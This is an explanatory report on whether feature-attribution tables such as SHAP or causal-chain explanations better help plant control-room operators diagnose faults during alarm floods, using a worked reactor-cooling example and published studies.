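# Causal-chain explanations and feature-attribution tables for control-room operators facing many alarms: evidence on comprehension, speed and reliance

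## Alarm floods and what operators need explained

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations run mostly under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and controllers adjust valves and motor speeds to keep those measurements near their targets. An operator in a control room follows the process on a few screens. The work gets hard when equipment fails, because the operator has to find out what has happened and correct it before automatic protection shuts the plant down or something worse happens.

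A decision aid is software that detects or diagnoses such a disturbance and advises the operator. Some aids use statistical models whose workings an operator cannot inspect, so their designers attach an explanation to the advice. One kind of explanation is a feature-attribution table, which gives a number for how much each input to the model, typically a sensor reading, contributed to the output. SHAP values, which divide the output among the inputs, are a common choice. Another kind is a causal-chain explanation, which describes which event in the plant caused which, from the first fault to the alarms now on the screen. Which kind helps an operator more depends a good deal on what alarms are and what operators do with them.

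### What counts as an alarm, and how many are too many

Two closely related standards supply the vocabulary. The American standard, ISA-18.2, is the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard, IEC 62682, is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The IEC adapted the standard's first edition from ISA-18.2.

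*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) quotes the ISA definition of an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a response". The IEC definition requires a "timely" response, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), webinar slides from the automation company ABB. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm, so ABB advises plants to keep normal events such as "pump stopped" out of the alarm system.

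A control system usually raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. When every alarm needed its own hardware, a process unit had perhaps 30 to 50. In software, adding an alarm takes a mouse click. Wang and colleagues studied a 300-megawatt generating unit in China that had alarms on 1,942 variables and averaged 119 alarms every ten minutes in March 2014.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them. Two standards define it numerically. The figures below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers that draws on both.

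| Measure, per operator | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | about 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Highest count in any 10 minutes | 10 alarms |
| An alarm flood begins | above 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| An alarm flood ends | below 5 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% |

ABB gives the same figures from the first edition of IEC 62682, except for a peak of fewer than 10 alarms. The limits suit large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells smaller plants to adjust them.

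The reason for the first row is that an operator takes about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement start returning to normal, by the IChemE Safety Centre's estimate. The flood threshold is therefore ten times the rate at which an operator can handle each alarm properly. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple.

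Plants in trouble far exceed the limit. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990s survey of 15 plants by Bransby and Jenkinson, in which peaks during upsets ranged from 72 to 625 alarms in ten minutes. The survey mostly did not divide the alarms by the number of operators on duty, so the load on each person may have been lower. Better alarm management since then has not removed the peaks. *Alarming discoveries* (Hollender, Evans and colleagues, 2016) plots six months of alarms from a petrochemical plant that averaged under one alarm in ten minutes, well within the limit. The plant still had floods of about 20 alarms in ten minutes quite regularly, and occasionally more than 100.

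### How one fault sets off many alarms

In a hypothetical plant, a pump sends cooling water to a reactor that gives off heat. The pump trips (shuts down unexpectedly), but it has no alarm of its own. The flow of cooling water falls, which sets off the first alarm, for low cooling flow. The reactor then heats up and sets off a high-temperature alarm. Pressure rises with temperature, so a high-pressure alarm comes third, and others follow.

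The example assumes that the pump stops without raising an alarm. This could happen in a plant that took ABB's advice about "pump stopped" too literally. However, the test plant in *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents operate a simulated chemical process, has a priority-1 alarm for pump trips.

The pump trip is the root cause, the first fault in the plant and the source of the other disturbances. A consequential alarm is one set off by the effects of a fault that has already raised another alarm, or should have. The pump trip should have raised an alarm but didn't, so every alarm in the example is consequential, including the low-flow alarm. An operator who scrolls back to the first entry in the list won't find the root cause there. Low flow could equally mean a closed valve or a burst pipe.

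Disturbances typically spread this way through connected equipment, setting off alarms in a certain order, as *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* describes. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) uses that order to reconstruct the path of a fault. Hollender and colleagues warn that the earliest alarm may not be the one nearest the cause, because the order also depends on how fast each part of the process reacts and where engineers have set the limits. If the temperature limit were tight and the flow limit generous, the reactor's high-temperature alarm in the example could sound first, and an operator following the list would look at the reactor instead of its cooling.

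Engineers can get rid of only some consequential alarms. Wang and colleagues separate nuisance alarms, which need no response, from correct ones, and use the term alarm flood for an excess of correct alarms. Filtering out noise does little against these floods, because the reactor really is too hot and its pressure too high. Hollender and colleagues likewise hold that well-chosen limits and delay timers cannot prevent them. A plant can automatically hide some alarms in situations its engineers have already studied, but it may hide one that matters. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey of methods for inferring causes from time series, describes consequential alarms as hard to suppress and suggests that knowing the causal relations between alarms would help. A designer who knew those relations could also show them to the operator.

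### The operator's four tasks

IEC models the operator's part in three steps: detecting a disturbance, diagnosing its root cause, and responding. Because sensors fail and alarms can be false, operators in practice need a fourth step, checking that the disturbance is real before they diagnose it.

**Noticing** a problem requires a signal that stands out and gives some indication of where the problem is and how urgent it is. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* explains that sound works well because it breaks an operator's concentration on the screen and prompts a search for the flashing light. In a flood the sound hardly stops, so it no longer alerts operators to a new problem. They will notice the first disturbance but may miss a second. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a lightning strike upset the process in 1994. Alarms then came every two or three seconds for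 several hours, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, and in that time several operators failed to spot liquid building up in a vessel. The vessel overfilled, and an explosion followed.

**Checking** requires a second source of information, such as another sensor that should move with the first, a maintenance record, or a colleague who can go and look. Meaningless alarms are common enough to make checking worthwhile. At the Chinese power station, Wang and colleagues counted 105 alarms in one hour from a single temperature variable. None lasted longer than two seconds, and all were measurement noise. In the cooling example, the check is fairly easy once the third alarm has arrived, because low flow, high temperature and high pressure fit together and three sensors are unlikely to fail together. With only the low-flow alarm, the flow sensor could well be faulty. But checking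 takes time. In *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, Foord describes the first Channel Tunnel fire, when the prescribed response began with a check for a false alarm. That step contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver about the fire, and the investigators recommended removing it.

**Finding the root cause** probably requires the most information. The operator needs to know the order of events, how the equipment is connected, and the state of equipment that has no alarm. Even that may not be enough, because sensors often cannot observe the fault itself. *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* makes this point by separating fault variables from measurable plant variables and the alarms derived from them.

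Foord reprints a story by Bransby and Jenkinson about an operator in an alarm flood. The story is fictional, but the operator's handling of the alarms is based on real events and on one plant trip that the research team watched. The operator, Reg, sees early on that an isolation valve has closed and tripped his reactor. For twenty minutes, with more than 30 alarms a minute coming in, he tries to save the rest of the plant and does not look at the alarm list. When he opens it, he skims eight pages and misses a high-level alarm on a surge tank in the middle of the fifth. A colleague later phones to tell him that the valve closed because a scaffolder slipped and shut off its air supply. The gas-release alarm sounds during that call. Software working from sensor readings alone could not have identified the scaffolder, because no sensor in the story registered him, but it might well have identified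 the surge tank.

**Acting** requires knowing the available actions, their effects, and the time left before automatic protection steps in. *OperAItor* describes the usual escalation from an alarm to an interlock (an automatic protective action) to a stop of the whole plant. It also cautions against treating each alarm as a separate control problem when one equipment fault has caused several. In the cooling example, venting the reactor would lower the pressure without restoring the cooling, while getting water flowing again would deal with the whole chain. HSE, the British safety regulator, asks plants in *Why is alarm management an issue?* to set alarm limits so that operators have time to respond before the situation escalates. In Foord's experience, the alarm is often set so close to the automatic trip that operators have very little chance to respond.

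Operators have to do all four tasks in the same few minutes. In the last 10.7 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Wang and colleagues. That is one every 2.3 seconds, or one every 4.7 seconds for each operator if they had split them perfectly. The steady-state target is one every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator with a poor alarm system to abandon it during an upset and look for the cause some other way, which is roughly what Reg does. A decision aid could provide another way, but only if the operator can take in its explanation at a glance or nearly so, since Reg probably would not have read a thirty-row table or a page of prose.

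### Explaining the model and explaining the plant

Suppose a decision aid monitors the reactor in the example and flags it as abnormal. An operator might want to know why the model gave that output, or what is happening in the plant. A correct answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

A feature attribution such as "mainly the high temperature and pressure, and to a lesser degree the low cooling flow" can accurately describe which readings drove the model's output. It does not mention the pump, and it could not if the pump's running state is not a model input, because feature attributions cover only inputs. A large contribution also does not show that a reading is a cause. The temperature may contribute most because the model is sensitive to it, even though in the plant it is an effect.

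The explanation "The pump tripped, so cooling flow fell, so the reactor heated up and its pressure rose" describes what happened in the plant. Even if it is true, it doesn't show how the model arrived at its warning. The model may have learned to react to a reading that merely happened to be unusual during past cooling failures, in which case it could miss the next one.

Operators have some use for both answers, at different moments. An explanation of the model can be quite valuable for checking a warning. If the warning depends almost entirely on one pressure sensor, and the operator knows that technicians are recalibrating that sensor today, the warning deserves little weight. Finding the root cause and choosing an action is the harder half of the job, and it requires an explanation of the plant. A causal chain looks like the better fit there, provided the chain is right. Software that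 built its chain from the alarm list alone would start at low cooling flow and miss the pump, just as the table does, and an operator under pressure may find a fluent but wrong explanation harder to doubt than a column of numbers.

No published study appears to have given operators both formats during an alarm flood and compared their performance, so these claims seem untested on operators at work. Related research includes industrial trials of one format alone, simulator studies of decision aids, and direct comparisons of explanation formats in other fields such as medicine. Only the studies from other fields compare the two formats, and their participants were not running a plant.

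## What a feature-attribution table says

A feature attribution splits one model output into contributions, one from each input. Suppose the output is an anomaly score, which rises as the plant departs from normal behaviour. A sensor's contribution is positive if its reading raised the score and negative if its reading lowered it. The table lists the contributions in order of size. *ASTRO* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for a water plant, shows them in a bar chart, with positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue.

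Different methods split the same output among the inputs differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that such disagreement need not mean either method is wrong, because the methods make different assumptions about what to compare a reading with.

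### Dividing the score among the sensors

Inputs act jointly, which makes the splitting hard. If a model reacts to high temperature and high pressure together, how much of the reaction belongs to each? The usual answer comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Let the players arrive one at a time, note how much the payoff rises as each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the payoff. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

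$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $d$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over all such groups.
- $v(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the readings in $S$.
- The square bracket is therefore the change in output when reading $i$ joins the group.
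- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$, and $0! = 1$. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Take the reactor that loses its cooling water when a pump trips. The model has three inputs: cooling flow F, reactor temperature T and reactor pressure P. Suppose it gives these anomaly scores, depending on which of the current readings it knows:

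| Known readings | none | F | T | P | F, T | F, P | T, P | F, T, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Three inputs can be added in six orders. In the order flow, temperature, pressure, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.20, then to 0.60, then to 0.80, so flow adds 0.10, temperature 0.40 and pressure 0.20. The same subtraction gives each input's contribution in the other five orders.

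| Order of arrival | F adds | T adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, T, P | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F, P, T | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| T, F, P | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| T, P, F | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| P, F, T | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P, T, F | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The formula gets the same result with less writing, because it groups together the orders that have the same inputs before $i$. For temperature:

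$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.60-0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.70-0.40) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.80-0.50) = 0.35$$

The temperature and pressure readings partly overlap, so each adds less when the model already has the other. The averaging splits this overlap evenly between them. An operator would see only the result, which would look something like the following.

| Sensor | Reading | Contribution |
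|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | High | +0.35 |
| Reactor pressure | High | +0.25 |
| Cooling-water flow | Low | +0.10 |
| Score with no readings known | | 0.10 |
| Anomaly score now | | 0.80 |

The sensor nearest the root cause ranks last, with a seventh of the total attribution. The attributions are calculated correctly, since this model's output responds more strongly to a hot reactor than to low flow. But an operator who reads importance as cause would check the reactor first and the cooling water third.

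### What SHAP adds

Shapley's formula needs $v(S)$, the output for an incomplete set of readings, and most models cannot run with readings missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, dealt with this in the method they named SHAP. They define $v(S)$ as the model's average output given the known readings, with the unknown ones varying as they do in a set of background data. With no reading known at all, this gives a baseline $\phi_0$, which is 0.10 in the cooling example. The SHAP values then account for the whole distance from the baseline to the actual output $f(x)$:

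$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i \qquad\text{here}\qquad 0.80 = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.25$$

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties. The values sum correctly, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$, so it does not guarantee one correct table. Two SHAP programs that fill in unknown readings differently can both produce values with these properties but rank the same sensors differently.

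SHAP also needs an approximation, because the number of combinations doubles with each input, from 8 with three sensors to about 2.3 quadrillion with 51. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs, although a faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees. For other models, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the combinations and estimates all the values together by weighted linear regression. A second run may draw a different sample, so two sensors with nearly equal SHAP values could swap rows without any change in the plant.

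### Reconstruction error, the cheaper attribution

Many anomaly detectors produce a simpler attribution as a by-product. Engineers train a neural network on data from normal operation, either to predict the next readings from recent ones or to compress the current readings into a few numbers and rebuild them. A network of the compressing kind is an autoencoder. It rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The reconstruction error of sensor $j$ is

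$$s_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

where $x_j$ is the actual reading and $\hat{x}_j$ is the network's version of it. The detector raises an alarm when the total or average error passes a threshold, and each sensor's share of the error serves as its attribution.

Suppose that, on a common scale, flow is 2 units below the network's version, temperature is 4 above and pressure is 3 above. The squared errors are 4, 16 and 9, so temperature accounts for 55% of the total, pressure for 31% and flow, again last, for 14%. Squaring also widens the gaps, so temperature gets four times flow's share although it is off by only twice as much.

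*Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses reconstruction errors to list the most affected signals, then finds their subsystem in a look-up table. The table is needed because the errors don't show which equipment a sensor belongs to. Other designs combine the errors with Shapley values. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) picks the inputs with the largest errors and computes which other inputs led the network to reconstruct them badly. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), on nuclear reactor signals, scores each signal by the change in total error when its normal behaviour replaces its actual behaviour.

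A faulty sensor can cause large raw errors on healthy sensors, a weakness that *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) calls "smearing". If a broken temperature sensor reads too high, a network that uses temperature to rebuild pressure will expect a high pressure, so the healthy pressure sensor shows a large error as well. In *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Root Cause Analysis for Wind Turbines*, one deviating wind-speed sensor produced large errors on many other inputs, and the ranking by raw error did not single it out. A method called ARCANA did single it out, by searching for a small set of corrections that would make the readings look normal and ranking sensors by the size of their corrections. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) averages these corrections over the whole anomaly and reports the top three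 inputs as candidate root causes.

ARCANA assumes that a fault disturbs only a few inputs. This assumption fits a broken sensor much better than a tripped pump, which causes real changes throughout the plant.

### What an alarm flood does to the table

Most tests of these rankings on industrial data don't involve operators. Researchers take recordings in which someone tampered with a known component, and check how high the software ranks that component. This test is easy in one respect, because the right answer is always one of the model's inputs, unlike the pump in the cooling example.

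The results are still poor. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) used 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators from two water systems in Singapore and a simulated chemical plant. At the moment of detection, the manipulated component had the largest reconstruction error in only 8% to 39% of detected cases, depending on the detector. It was missing from the top ten at least a quarter of the time. SHAP did no better with the three neural-network detectors, placing the manipulated component 19% to 22% of the way down the list on average, compared with 14% to 19% for reconstruction error and about 50% for a random ranking.

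One reason is that sensors in a plant are correlated. Kernel SHAP normally fills in unknown readings as if they were independent of the known ones. To get the score of 0.50 for temperature alone, the software would have to run the model on a very hot reactor at normal pressure, a state that may never occur. The model was not trained on such states, so its output for them may mean little, but that output is still included in the average. The alternative is to fill in conditional values, which are those that normally accompany the known readings. This avoids impossible states but can credit a sensor that the model ignores, because its reading carries information about another sensor. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which they are not in an alarm flood.

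The choice can matter a great deal. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested both approaches on data from a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. For each sensor, their method finds the three normal periods that best match the present behaviour of the other sensors, and takes that sensor's readings from those periods. On average, the top three rows included just over half (54%) of the true root-cause sensors. With Kernel SHAP the figure was 5.5%, slightly worse than picking three of the 51 at random (5.9%). The set-up probably explains part of SHAP's poor result, because Mishra and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and Fung and colleagues found SHAP well above chance on data that included the same plant.

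The choice of baseline also changes the table. Suppose the reactor normally runs at this high pressure when it makes a certain product, and engineers take that state as the baseline. The baseline score becomes 0.40. Pressure now matches the baseline, so it gets zero, while temperature gets 0.30 and flow 0.10. The model, the readings and the anomaly score have not changed. During an alarm flood, the right baseline is often unclear because half the plant may be on reduced load or already shut down. An operator cannot judge whether the baseline is suitable unless the table shows it, and Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the baseline when they use attributions.

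A table's accuracy also depends on when it is computed. In one attack that Fung and colleagues analysed, the detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after someone falsified a chemical sensor's reading. By then the plant had responded and many other readings had drifted, so a table computed at the alarm mixed the manipulation with its consequences. With one detector, SHAP's average placement of the true cause improved from 22% to 17% of the way down the list when the data began exactly when the attack did, but in a real plant nobody knows that starting time. Mishra and colleagues describe a related problem, "flickering" attributions, in which the true cause drops in and out of the top rows.

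The cooling example shows how a table can get worse as evidence comes in. At first only the flow is abnormal, and it has the entire attribution, 0.10. When the temperature rises, it appears above flow with 0.40. When the pressure also rises, the table becomes the one printed earlier, with flow at the bottom, still at 0.10. An operator could work out the order of events from watching all three versions, but not from the last one alone.

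### Putting causal knowledge into the numbers

Ordinary SHAP values with independent inputs cover only the direct effect of each reading on the model. Low flow also raises the score indirectly, by heating the reactor, and temperature and pressure collect the credit for that. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed to count both effects by changing the definition of $v$:

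$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $X$ is all the inputs, and $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the inputs in $S$ to their present values and letting the others respond. Cutting the flow would raise temperature and pressure, but forcing the pressure up would not reduce the flow.

Heskes and colleagues compared ordinary SHAP values with causal Shapley values on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They chose a day in October and a day in December, both at about 13°C and with similar predictions. Ordinary SHAP values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, attributing the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal Shapley values gave different explanations because they also attributed part of each prediction to the season, and 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

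Suppose that in the reactor, low flow always causes high temperature, high temperature always causes high pressure, and nothing runs the other way. Setting the flow low now gives a score of 0.80, because the other two readings follow. Setting the temperature high gives 0.70, because pressure follows but flow stays normal. Setting the pressure high gives only 0.40. Any combination that includes low flow scores 0.80, and high temperature with high pressure still scores 0.70. Averaging over the same six orders now puts flow at the top with 0.35, followed by temperature with 0.25 and pressure with 0.10. An asymmetric variant averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives flow the entire 0.70. Heskes and colleagues think this variant may suit events with a clear order in time, but warn that it is more sensitive to mistakes in the assumed causal structure.

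Someone has to supply the causal structure, though a partial ordering of the inputs is enough. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) did so for a robot arm with eight inputs. Credit moved from the measured distances between arm and lever to the joint angles that determine them, which the researchers considered more sensible. Their software also forced them to assume some causal links they knew were absent or doubtful. For instance, the lever's target angle had to go somewhere in the ordering, although it affects none of the other inputs.

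Feedback loops in industrial plants pose a further difficulty. If a controller adjusts the cooling flow in response to temperature, each affects the other. Heskes and colleagues can handle such loops by giving the inputs the same place in the causal ordering, but then the ordering doesn't show which input changed first. A plant with many control loops might lose much of the useful ordering this way.

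Even with a perfect ordering, the result is still one number per sensor. An operator can rank flow (0.35), temperature (0.25) and pressure (0.10), but cannot tell from these numbers that the flow fell first, or that the reactor heated up because water was no longer carrying heat away. The table also gives no reason to restart the pump, which still has no row. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) builds a graph of the plant's connections into its attribution method, but the connections have no direction, so users must work out what affected what from their knowledge of the control logic. Heskes and colleagues left it to future user studies to test whether causal Shapley values help people.

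### What a table does well

A feature-attribution table is compact and needs very little preparation. Kernel SHAP only has to run the model repeatedly, so it can explain any model, including one whose internals the plant's engineers cannot see. A causal-chain explanation requires causal graphs or similar knowledge of the plant, which somebody has to build and keep up to date.

A table can show an operator where to look even when it misses the exact component. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts Shapley values to time series from industrial plants. It first groups the inputs, for instance by process stage, and then computes one value for each group. In one attack on a valve, the valve was not in the top three rows, but the correct stage received 60% of the credit, compared with 34% under ordinary SHAP. In an attack on another valve, *ShaTS* again ranked the correct stage first, with 32%, while ordinary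 SHAP ranked the wrong one first.

Narrowing the search in this way could save effort. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) reasoned that a case with many inputs will not fit into a person's working memory, and that SHAP values might direct attention to a part small enough to fit. However, their experiments with students found no significant gain in performance.

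Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners, mostly security specialists and engineers, to rate hypothetical tables of different lengths and accuracy from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of all 34 sensors and actuators, which could not miss the component responsible, scored 2.43. A list of ten that missed it 5% of the time scored 4.29, but a list of ten that missed it 40% of the time scored 1.57. At about the accuracy of the best method in the study, which combined several attributions, only the twenty-row list reached "moderately useful". These ratings are opinions from people who were not dealing with a fault at the time. In an alarm flood, twenty rows is probably too many to read, and with current methods a shorter list would leave out the component responsible more often.

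## What a causal-chain explanation says

A causal-chain explanation rests on a causal graph, which is a map of what can cause what in the plant. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCause*, define such a graph for alarms. Each node is a type of alarm, and an arrow from A to B means that alarm A may trigger alarm B. The arrow is shorthand, because an alarm is only a signal. In the reactor that loses its cooling water, the low flow heats the reactor and the low-flow alarm merely reports it. The graph for that reactor is a single line:

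low cooling flow → high reactor temperature → high reactor pressure

### From the graph to a text

Engineers can draw the arrows from their knowledge of the plant. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), a method for finding root causes, uses an expert graph with 92 nodes and 104 arrows. The work increases quickly as the system grows, and Zan and colleagues consider it impractical for large systems. Their data contain 194 types of alarm, with 37,442 possible arrows between them.

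Alternatively, a program can infer the causal arrows from alarm logs by looking for alarms that tend to follow one another, or that stay statistically related after it accounts for all the others. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) lists earlier methods that extracted causal links from alarm databases, but notes that nobody had used them to help operators trace a cause in real time.

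Once it has a graph, the software keeps only the alarms that are now active and the arrows between them. It then looks for active alarms that have no active cause. If $A$ is the set of active alarms and $\mathrm{Pa}(a)$ is the set of direct causes of alarm $a$ in the graph, the root alarms are

$$R = \{a \in A : \mathrm{Pa}(a) \cap A = \varnothing\}$$

High pressure has an active cause, high temperature, which has an active cause, low flow. Low flow has no active cause, so it is the only root alarm. The arrows lead from low flow to the other two alarms, so this one root accounts for all three.

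That is better than the attribution table for the same alarms, which put flow last, but it still leaves out the pump. To include the pump, the graph needs nodes for events that have no alarm. It also needs separate nodes for the flow and the flow alarm, because a broken sensor can set off the alarm while the water runs normally.

| Cause | Direct effects |
|---|---|
| Pump trip | Low cooling flow |
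| Faulty flow sensor | Low-flow alarm |
| Low cooling flow | Low-flow alarm, high reactor temperature |
| High reactor temperature | High-temperature alarm, high reactor pressure |
| High reactor pressure | High-pressure alarm |

The low-flow alarm now has two possible origins. A pump trip leads to all three alarms. A faulty flow sensor leads to the low-flow alarm only and leaves the hot reactor unexplained. The software therefore puts the pump trip first, and an operator would see something like this:

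> **The likely root cause is a tripped cooling-water pump.** The pump stopped, so cooling flow fell. The reactor heated up, and its pressure rose with the temperature. This explains all three active alarms. The pump has no alarm of its own, so someone needs to check whether it is running.

The 46-word text takes about twelve seconds to read at an ordinary speed. At Milford Haven, roughly five more alarms would have arrived in that time. An operator in a hurry could stop after the bold line and miss the last sentence, which is where the pump trip is described as an inference.

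### Weighing the candidates

A Bayesian network attaches probabilities to the arrows, which so far have been all or nothing. *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a graph in which each node has a probability for each of its states, given the states of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of any combination of events. For instance, if each of the four links from the pump trip to the high-pressure alarm holds about 97.4% of the time, the whole chain holds about 90% of the time.

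Suppose that, before any alarm sounds, the probability of a pump trip is 0.02 and that of a faulty flow sensor is 0.03. These are the priors. A pump trip sets off all three alarms with probability 0.90. With a faulty flow sensor the figure is only 0.05, because something else would have to heat the reactor at the same time. If one of these two faults is the cause, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{pump trip} \mid \text{three alarms}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.03 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.0195} \approx 0.92$$

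The faulty sensor gets the remaining 8%.

The diagnosis of a pump trip depends mostly on the later alarms. If both faults are about equally likely to set off the low-flow alarm, that alarm alone gives a pump trip a probability of only 40% (0.02 out of 0.05), so a sensor fault is more likely. The temperature and pressure alarms raise the probability of a pump trip to 92%. In the attribution table, the same two alarms moved the flow reading to the bottom.

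The 92% depends heavily on the list of candidates. If the list also includes a closed valve, with a prior of 0.01 and the same 0.90 chance of setting off all three alarms, the probability of a pump trip drops to 63% and the valve gets 32%, even though nothing in the plant has changed. An operator who sees "92%" can't tell whether the software considered a valve.

Twitchell and colleagues point out that the arrows in a Bayesian network encode statistical dependence, while people tend to reason in terms of causes. The chain from flow to temperature to pressure implies the same pattern of dependence as its exact reverse, so a program that ignores timing and engineering knowledge cannot determine which way the arrows should point.

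### How recent systems build chains

Researchers tested the four systems below on recorded or simulated data, without operators, so the results can show whether the chains are correct but not whether they help operators.

Zan and colleagues start with a graph learned from logs and correct it using past incidents in which experts had marked the root alarms. When the graph identifies the wrong root alarms, a language model proposes arrows to add, remove or reverse. Ordinary code rejects any edit that creates a loop and keeps the graph that identifies exactly the right root alarms in the most incidents. The language model is not used to diagnose new incidents, so an operator could trace each diagnosis to particular arrows.

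The main test used 10,922 incidents from a telecommunication network in Jakarta, with an average of 44 alarms each. On incidents held back for testing, the corrected graph found the exact set of root alarms 89.6% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original graph. A random ordering of the alarms scored 62.2%, so many of the incidents must have been easy. On artificial networks with 50 alarm types and up to five root alarms, the corrected graph found the exact set in only 27.2% of incidents.

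These scores cover only the start of the chain. If an expert marks only low flow as a root, high pressure must have some active cause, but the label doesn't identify it. An arrow to high pressure from temperature or directly from flow would be consistent with the label. Two graphs can therefore have the same root but show the operator different sequences of events after it. Nobody knows the true chains in the Jakarta data, so Zan and colleagues could not check the graphs against them.

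Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, combine the wording of alarms with their timing. A language model rates how much each alarm text sounds like a cause and how much like an effect, and these ratings become prior probabilities for the arrows. The researchers then use the timestamps to update these probabilities with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of the events it triggers.

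The test used simulated alarms from a chemical plant. With 50 alarms in five groups, the method found 93% of the true arrows, and 22% of the arrows it reported were false. Without the information from the wording, 45% were false. With 500 alarms in 16 groups, it found 65% of the true arrows, and a third of the arrows it reported were false. A real plant would probably be harder, because the simulation generated its alarm times with a Hawkes process, which the method also uses. Each node is a whole group of alarms, such as "feed" or "reactor", so a chain built from these nodes could not identify a particular pump.

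Xiao and colleagues also applied the method to 97 real alarms from machines that test computer chips, where no true graph was available for comparison. The resulting graph included an arrow from alarms at the test site to alarms at the input side. They suggest that a test-site failure stops the machine, people clear and restart it, and input alarms appear during the restart. If so, this part of the causal chain runs through the operators' actions and does not show a fault spreading through equipment, though it may still be useful to know.

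Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, take the links in their causal chains from the attention weights of an anomaly detector. The detector is a neural network that estimates each sensor's reading partly from the other sensors, and the weights show how much it uses each one. The researchers tested the detector on recorded attacks on a small water-treatment plant built for research. With sensor data, it raised 20 alarms, and the links were right or partly right for 12 of them. With network traffic, it raised 22 alarms, and the links were right or partly right for 14.

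The "partly right" category is generous because it includes arrows that point the wrong way, which in a causal chain would swap cause and effect. The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts in the plant, did the judging. They also found that the true source often went undetected when an attack spread through the system. Strictly speaking, attention weights explain the model. Without information about the plant's layout, they linked pumps and valves that merely behaved alike, even when these were far apart. Adding the layout removed many of these links but risked removing some real long-range ones.

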